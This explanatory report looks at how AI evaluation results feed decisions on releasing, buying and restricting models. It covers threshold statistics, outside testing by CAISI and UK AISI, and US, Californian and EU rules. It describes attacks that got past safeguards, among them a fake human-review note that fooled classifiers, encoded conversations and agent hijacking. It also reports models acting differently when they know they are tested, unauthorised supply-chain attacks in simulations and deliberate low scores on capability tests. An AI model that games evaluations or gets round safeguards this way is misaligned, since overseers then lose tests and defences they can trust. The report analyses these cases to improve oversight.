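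They also test only short questions with short answers. V4 did worst on hacking puzzles and PortBench, where an agent works through many steps and uses tools. A fault in how the servers handled long conversations or tool calls might not affect GPQA-Diamond at all. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's published agent results would be a better check, although differences in scaffolds and token budgets make those results harder to match. CAISI's own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to those differences.

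CAISI could resolve more of the dispute by releasing a table of which model solved which task on its public benchmarks. Outsiders could then refit the IRT model with other weights, calculate paired differences, and see how the lag changes when they leave out any one benchmark. PortBench's tasks could stay secret, because such a table needs only task numbers and scores.

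## Using the results to decide on release, purchase and restriction

CAISI's reports give scores with margins of error, but most decisions about a model are yes or no, such as whether a developer releases it or an agency buys it. To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold and settle what will happen on either side of it. Developers and buyers also have options between yes and no. A developer can add safeguards, admit only customers it has checked, or delay the release while it runs more tests, and a buyer can start with a small trial.

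### Choosing the threshold

Suppose officials decide that a model needs special restrictions if it can complete at least half of a certain kind of hacking task. They run it on 60 tasks and restrict it if it completes 30 or more. A model with a true success rate of 55% completes 33 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(60 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 3.9.

It therefore completes 29 or fewer, and escapes the restrictions, about 18% of the time. With 240 tasks, the chance drops to about 5%.

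Officials can also make the opposite mistake and restrict a model whose true rate is below the line. The table gives both risks, for a model five points above the line and a model five points below it:

| Tasks | A model passes if it completes | Model with a true rate of 55% passes | Model with a true rate of 45% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Fewer than 30 | 18% | 26% |
| 240 | Fewer than 120 | 5% | 7% |
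| 60 | 23 or fewer | Under 1% | 82% |
| 240 | 106 or fewer | Under 0.1% | 58% |

The last two rows use a stricter rule, which requires the developer to show that the model is below the line. A model passes only if its score is so low that a model exactly on the line would score that low less than 5% of the time. This rule almost eliminates false passes, but it also fails most models that are slightly below the line.

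The better rule depends on the consequences of each mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten access after a false pass, so the ordinary rule may be good enough. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to use the strict rule before releasing one.

Officials can also plan for results too close to the line to support a decision. On the 240-task test, they might allow release at 106 or fewer successes and require extra safeguards at 134 or more. In between, they could limit the model to vetted users while testers run more tasks. This would be the usual outcome for models near the line, since a model with a true rate of 55% would score in the middle band about 58% of the time. Running more tasks won't practically settle every case, because holding both error rates to 5% takes about 270 tasks for models five points from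 the line but about 6,800 for models one point from it.

Officials should also set the threshold before anyone sees a score. If a popular model scores 52% and the threshold is still open to discussion, someone will probably find a reason to set it at 55%.

These calculations don't correct for poor elicitation, and a larger test can make the problem worse. Suppose a model could complete 55% of the tasks with good prompts but completes only 45% with the tester's prompts. Under the ordinary rule, it passes the 60-task test 74% of the time and the 240-task test 93% of the time, because the extra tasks only give a more precise estimate of the 45% rate.

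### Thresholds that a single success can cross

Some thresholds depend on whether a model can do something at all, not on how often it does it. OpenAI's safety framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level after an investigation in which the model built a complete attack on a web browser. When the browser opened a certain file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

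One success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, provided that staff confirm it was genuine. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 failures, the upper limit is about 3%. Even that rate might be enough for an attacker, because 100 tries would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

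The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model misbehaves. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, although the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Crossing it committed the company to safeguards, during development as well as before deployment, against criminals using the model to attack well-defended systems and against the model itself taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the investigation and judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient, so the case for involving outside testers is strongest here.

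### Fixes that companies credit to outside testers

The clearest evidence that outside testers have changed a product comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to study the design and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

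UK AISI's part began in May 2025 and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for ways around the safeguards against using the models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some filters.

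Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect attempts to get forbidden help from a model, before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that a false note saying a person had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers, which Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised whole conversations in a code that the classifiers did not recognise, and Anthropic redesigned the system in response instead of blocking that one trick. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they learned immediately whether a change to an attack had helped.

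These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative. But they admit specific faults, which makes their accounts more credible than general praise would be. Neither company mentions a release that the findings delayed or cancelled. None of the fixes came from a benchmark score. The testers handed over attacks that engineers could repeat and then block, whereas the engineers could not have learned what to repair from a score of 40% on a hacking benchmark.

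Both companies also found ongoing work more useful than a single test before launch. The ChatGPT Agent case was similar: CAISI's first conclusion about the flaws was wrong, and CAISI needed more time to correct it.

### Test results and release dates in 2026

UK AISI's tests in 2026 produced scores that anyone could read, but after the decisions they might have informed.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to a small group of partners. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of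 ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The published results gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's warnings without relying on Anthropic. They can't have caused the restriction, which came first, although the institute may have shared findings privately earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that by early June Anthropic had added another 150 organisations to a group that included big technology companies and banks.

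The simulated networks in UK AISI's test had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that it was unclear whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens.

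With only ten attempts, the finishing rate is also very uncertain. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, so an official with a threshold of 25% could not have told whether the model was above or below it.

UK AISI also published its finding on GPT-6 Astra after the model's release. Astra came out on 3 September, and on 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Customers who chose Astra before then did not have this finding. If OpenAI received it earlier, the company's safeguards may already have reflected it.

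### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI itself made the most drastic of these decisions. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026).

The same document describes the current process for such decisions, in which a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees to release outside the company, and has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

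Delaying a flagship model costs money and helps competitors, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes those standards seriously, but weaker evidence that the system is sound. OpenAI has not published a score or a threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or check a later decision to release it. OpenAI also made the decision after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which led it to tighten its requirements for training, testing and release. A company without a recent public failure might have chosen differently.

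### Voluntary testing in the United States

No federal law makes an American developer submit a model for testing before it is released. The nearest thing is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
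2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two choose those partners together.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. A benchmark result therefore affects the government's access to a model, but not the company's permission to release it. A company that expects to cross the threshold can avoid the designation by never asking. Thirty days is also short compared with the roughly three months UK AISI spent on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025.

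NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises on this process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not list the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, among the agencies responsible for the classified benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standard. These centres have secure facilities and depend on government contracts, not on the developers whose models they would examine. The government would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to an advanced model gives a company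 an advantage.

Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training on its tasks. But secrecy also hid FrontierMath's errors, and it could hide a faulty hacking threshold for just as long. Research centres with cleared staff could check the tasks without publishing them, though the federation concedes that this would take more time and money.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the process. According to a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign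 ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord gives outside evaluators a formal role, but the companies can choose them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that it leaves standards to regular meetings among the companies. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work, so a company could pass without a comparable score for its model becoming public. Two companies could also pass under very different thresholds.

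CAISI would be an obvious place to develop a common method, but it still lacks a permanent leader. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Duties under state and European law

California has gone further than the federal government, but it regulates disclosure more than testing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets large developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that states those thresholds and explains how they set them and how they assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part,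 though they don't have to hire any. The state can fine a developer for departing from its own framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act before they understand a fast-changing technology, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence now that lawmakers can use to write better rules later, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report's main recommendations for California are to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

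The law works as intended only if someone in government can check the companies' claims. If a developer reports that its model scored 35% against a threshold of 50%, the state would need at least the number of tasks, the token budget and some evidence that the developer tried to get the model's best performance to interpret the score. Without these, the state could confirm that the developer followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure could have detected a dangerous model.

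The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art and to deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can run its own evaluations, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad test result in Europe can therefore lead to an order that an American agency has no power to give.

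Independent experts drew up a code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign still have to comply with the Act by other means. Signatories define risk levels in advance by what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. This resembles the strict rule in the table of hacking tests, which requires a score well below the line. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions, such as when the developer can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process.

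Britain has not followed the European model. UK AISI states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It plans instead to work with them on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Its published test results can embarrass a company or reassure its customers, but they don't oblige anyone to change a release.

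### Buying models for government

Governments have more power as customers. An agency that cannot stop a company from releasing a model can still refuse to buy it.

In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to measure performance, security and usefulness in agencies' work, guidelines for assessing models before use, and tools for checking them afterwards. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests.

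The checks after purchase matter because a supplier can update a model, or a hosting company can change its settings, without changing the name on the contract. However, NIST's announcement sets no minimum score and does not specify what would happen to a model that did badly. GSA presents the partnership as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster. That is a reasonable aim, but a purchasing office also needs a rule for when to reject a model.

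In purchasing, several suppliers usually compete, which makes it more likely that at least one model that is too weak will reach the minimum score by luck. Suppose an agency will consider only models that solve at least 70 of 100 test items, and ten suppliers each offer a model that can really solve 65% of such items. Each model has about a 17% chance of reaching 70. If the results are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will qualify. Models that take the same test tend to fail the same items, which lowers that figure somewhat. The agency can reduce this risk at little expense by testing the winner again on new items before it signs the contract.

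The agency could also reject a good model, since one that can solve 72% of such items would miss the 70-item minimum about 29% of the time. If the agency has few acceptable suppliers, it could let a model that narrowly misses take a second, larger test, as long as it announces this option to everyone beforehand.

Governments have also restricted what they buy for reasons that have little to do with measured ability. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Accuracy is fairly easy to test on questions with agreed answers. Agencies would have to define neutrality before they could test it, because two officials might mark the same answer about taxes or immigration differently. The definition would determine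 which suppliers qualify, much as a threshold does.

Australia and several American states barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mostly over concerns about security and where users' data would go. CAISI first published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models months later. Acting before the evaluation was not necessarily a mistake, because a high score would not have resolved the concern about data.

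In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 1 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic", but two days later Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said the company remained a risk for defence purposes. The Pentagon objected to the conditions Anthropic set on the use of its models, which no benchmark measures.

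### Whether scores should decide a release

Sceptics of score-based decisions can point to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had similar scores but were launched differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish the simulated company attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it announced an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some people concluded from the similar scores and OpenAI's different launch that Anthropic had exaggerated.

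The scores alone are not enough to decide which company was right. UK AISI's first report had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, so the model's score changed between reports by more than the gap between the two models. A rule based only on these results would have treated the models alike. Depending on the threshold, that might have meant restricting GPT-5.5 or releasing Mythos Preview widely. The two companies also had different safeguards, customers and access plans, all of which affect how much harm a capable model can do.

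Anthropic argued in a 13 November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then give the same information after the user has changed the context over several messages. A model that is easily persuaded to give harmful information could therefore pass a refusal benchmark.

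A threshold that triggers restrictions may also lead a developer to prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas on most benchmarks it wants a high one. It could put little effort into prompting the model, or submit one version after another until one passes. A model with a true rate of 55% has an 18% chance of passing the 60-task test under the ordinary rule. If five similar versions took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. The model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. OpenAI lists findings about this awareness among the reasons for caution in reading Astra's results.

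An imperfect test is still worth using, because officials will have to decide anyway, and without it they would rely on the developer's description of its own product. Even a small test distinguishes models with very different abilities. A model that could complete 80% of the hacking tasks would almost never score below 50% on 60 of them. The test also provides some information about models near the 50% threshold. Suppose officials think a model's true rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45%. If it passes the 60-task test by scoring below 50%, the probability that its true rate is 55% falls from 50% to about 20%.

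But the calculation assumes that the tester got the model to do its best and that the tasks resemble real attacks. If neither is true, a pass may provide no information, and it can do harm if officials respond by dropping other precautions. In the January 2025 tests of agent hijacking, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks developed by the testers raised the rate to 81%. With a 50% threshold, officials would have cleared the agent after the first result and restricted it after the second.

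A sensible compromise is to treat high and low scores differently. A high score on a sound test of dangerous abilities should be enough for officials to require safeguards or limit access until someone shows that the danger is smaller than it looks. A low score should count in favour of release, but officials should also want evidence from people who attacked the model and its safeguards, a record of how hard the testers tried, and a plan for monitoring after release. This will sometimes hold back a harmless model. With 60 tasks, the ordinary rule stops a model with a true rate of 45% about a quarter of the time. The developer should then be able to ask for a larger test with new tasks, but not for a retake of the small one.
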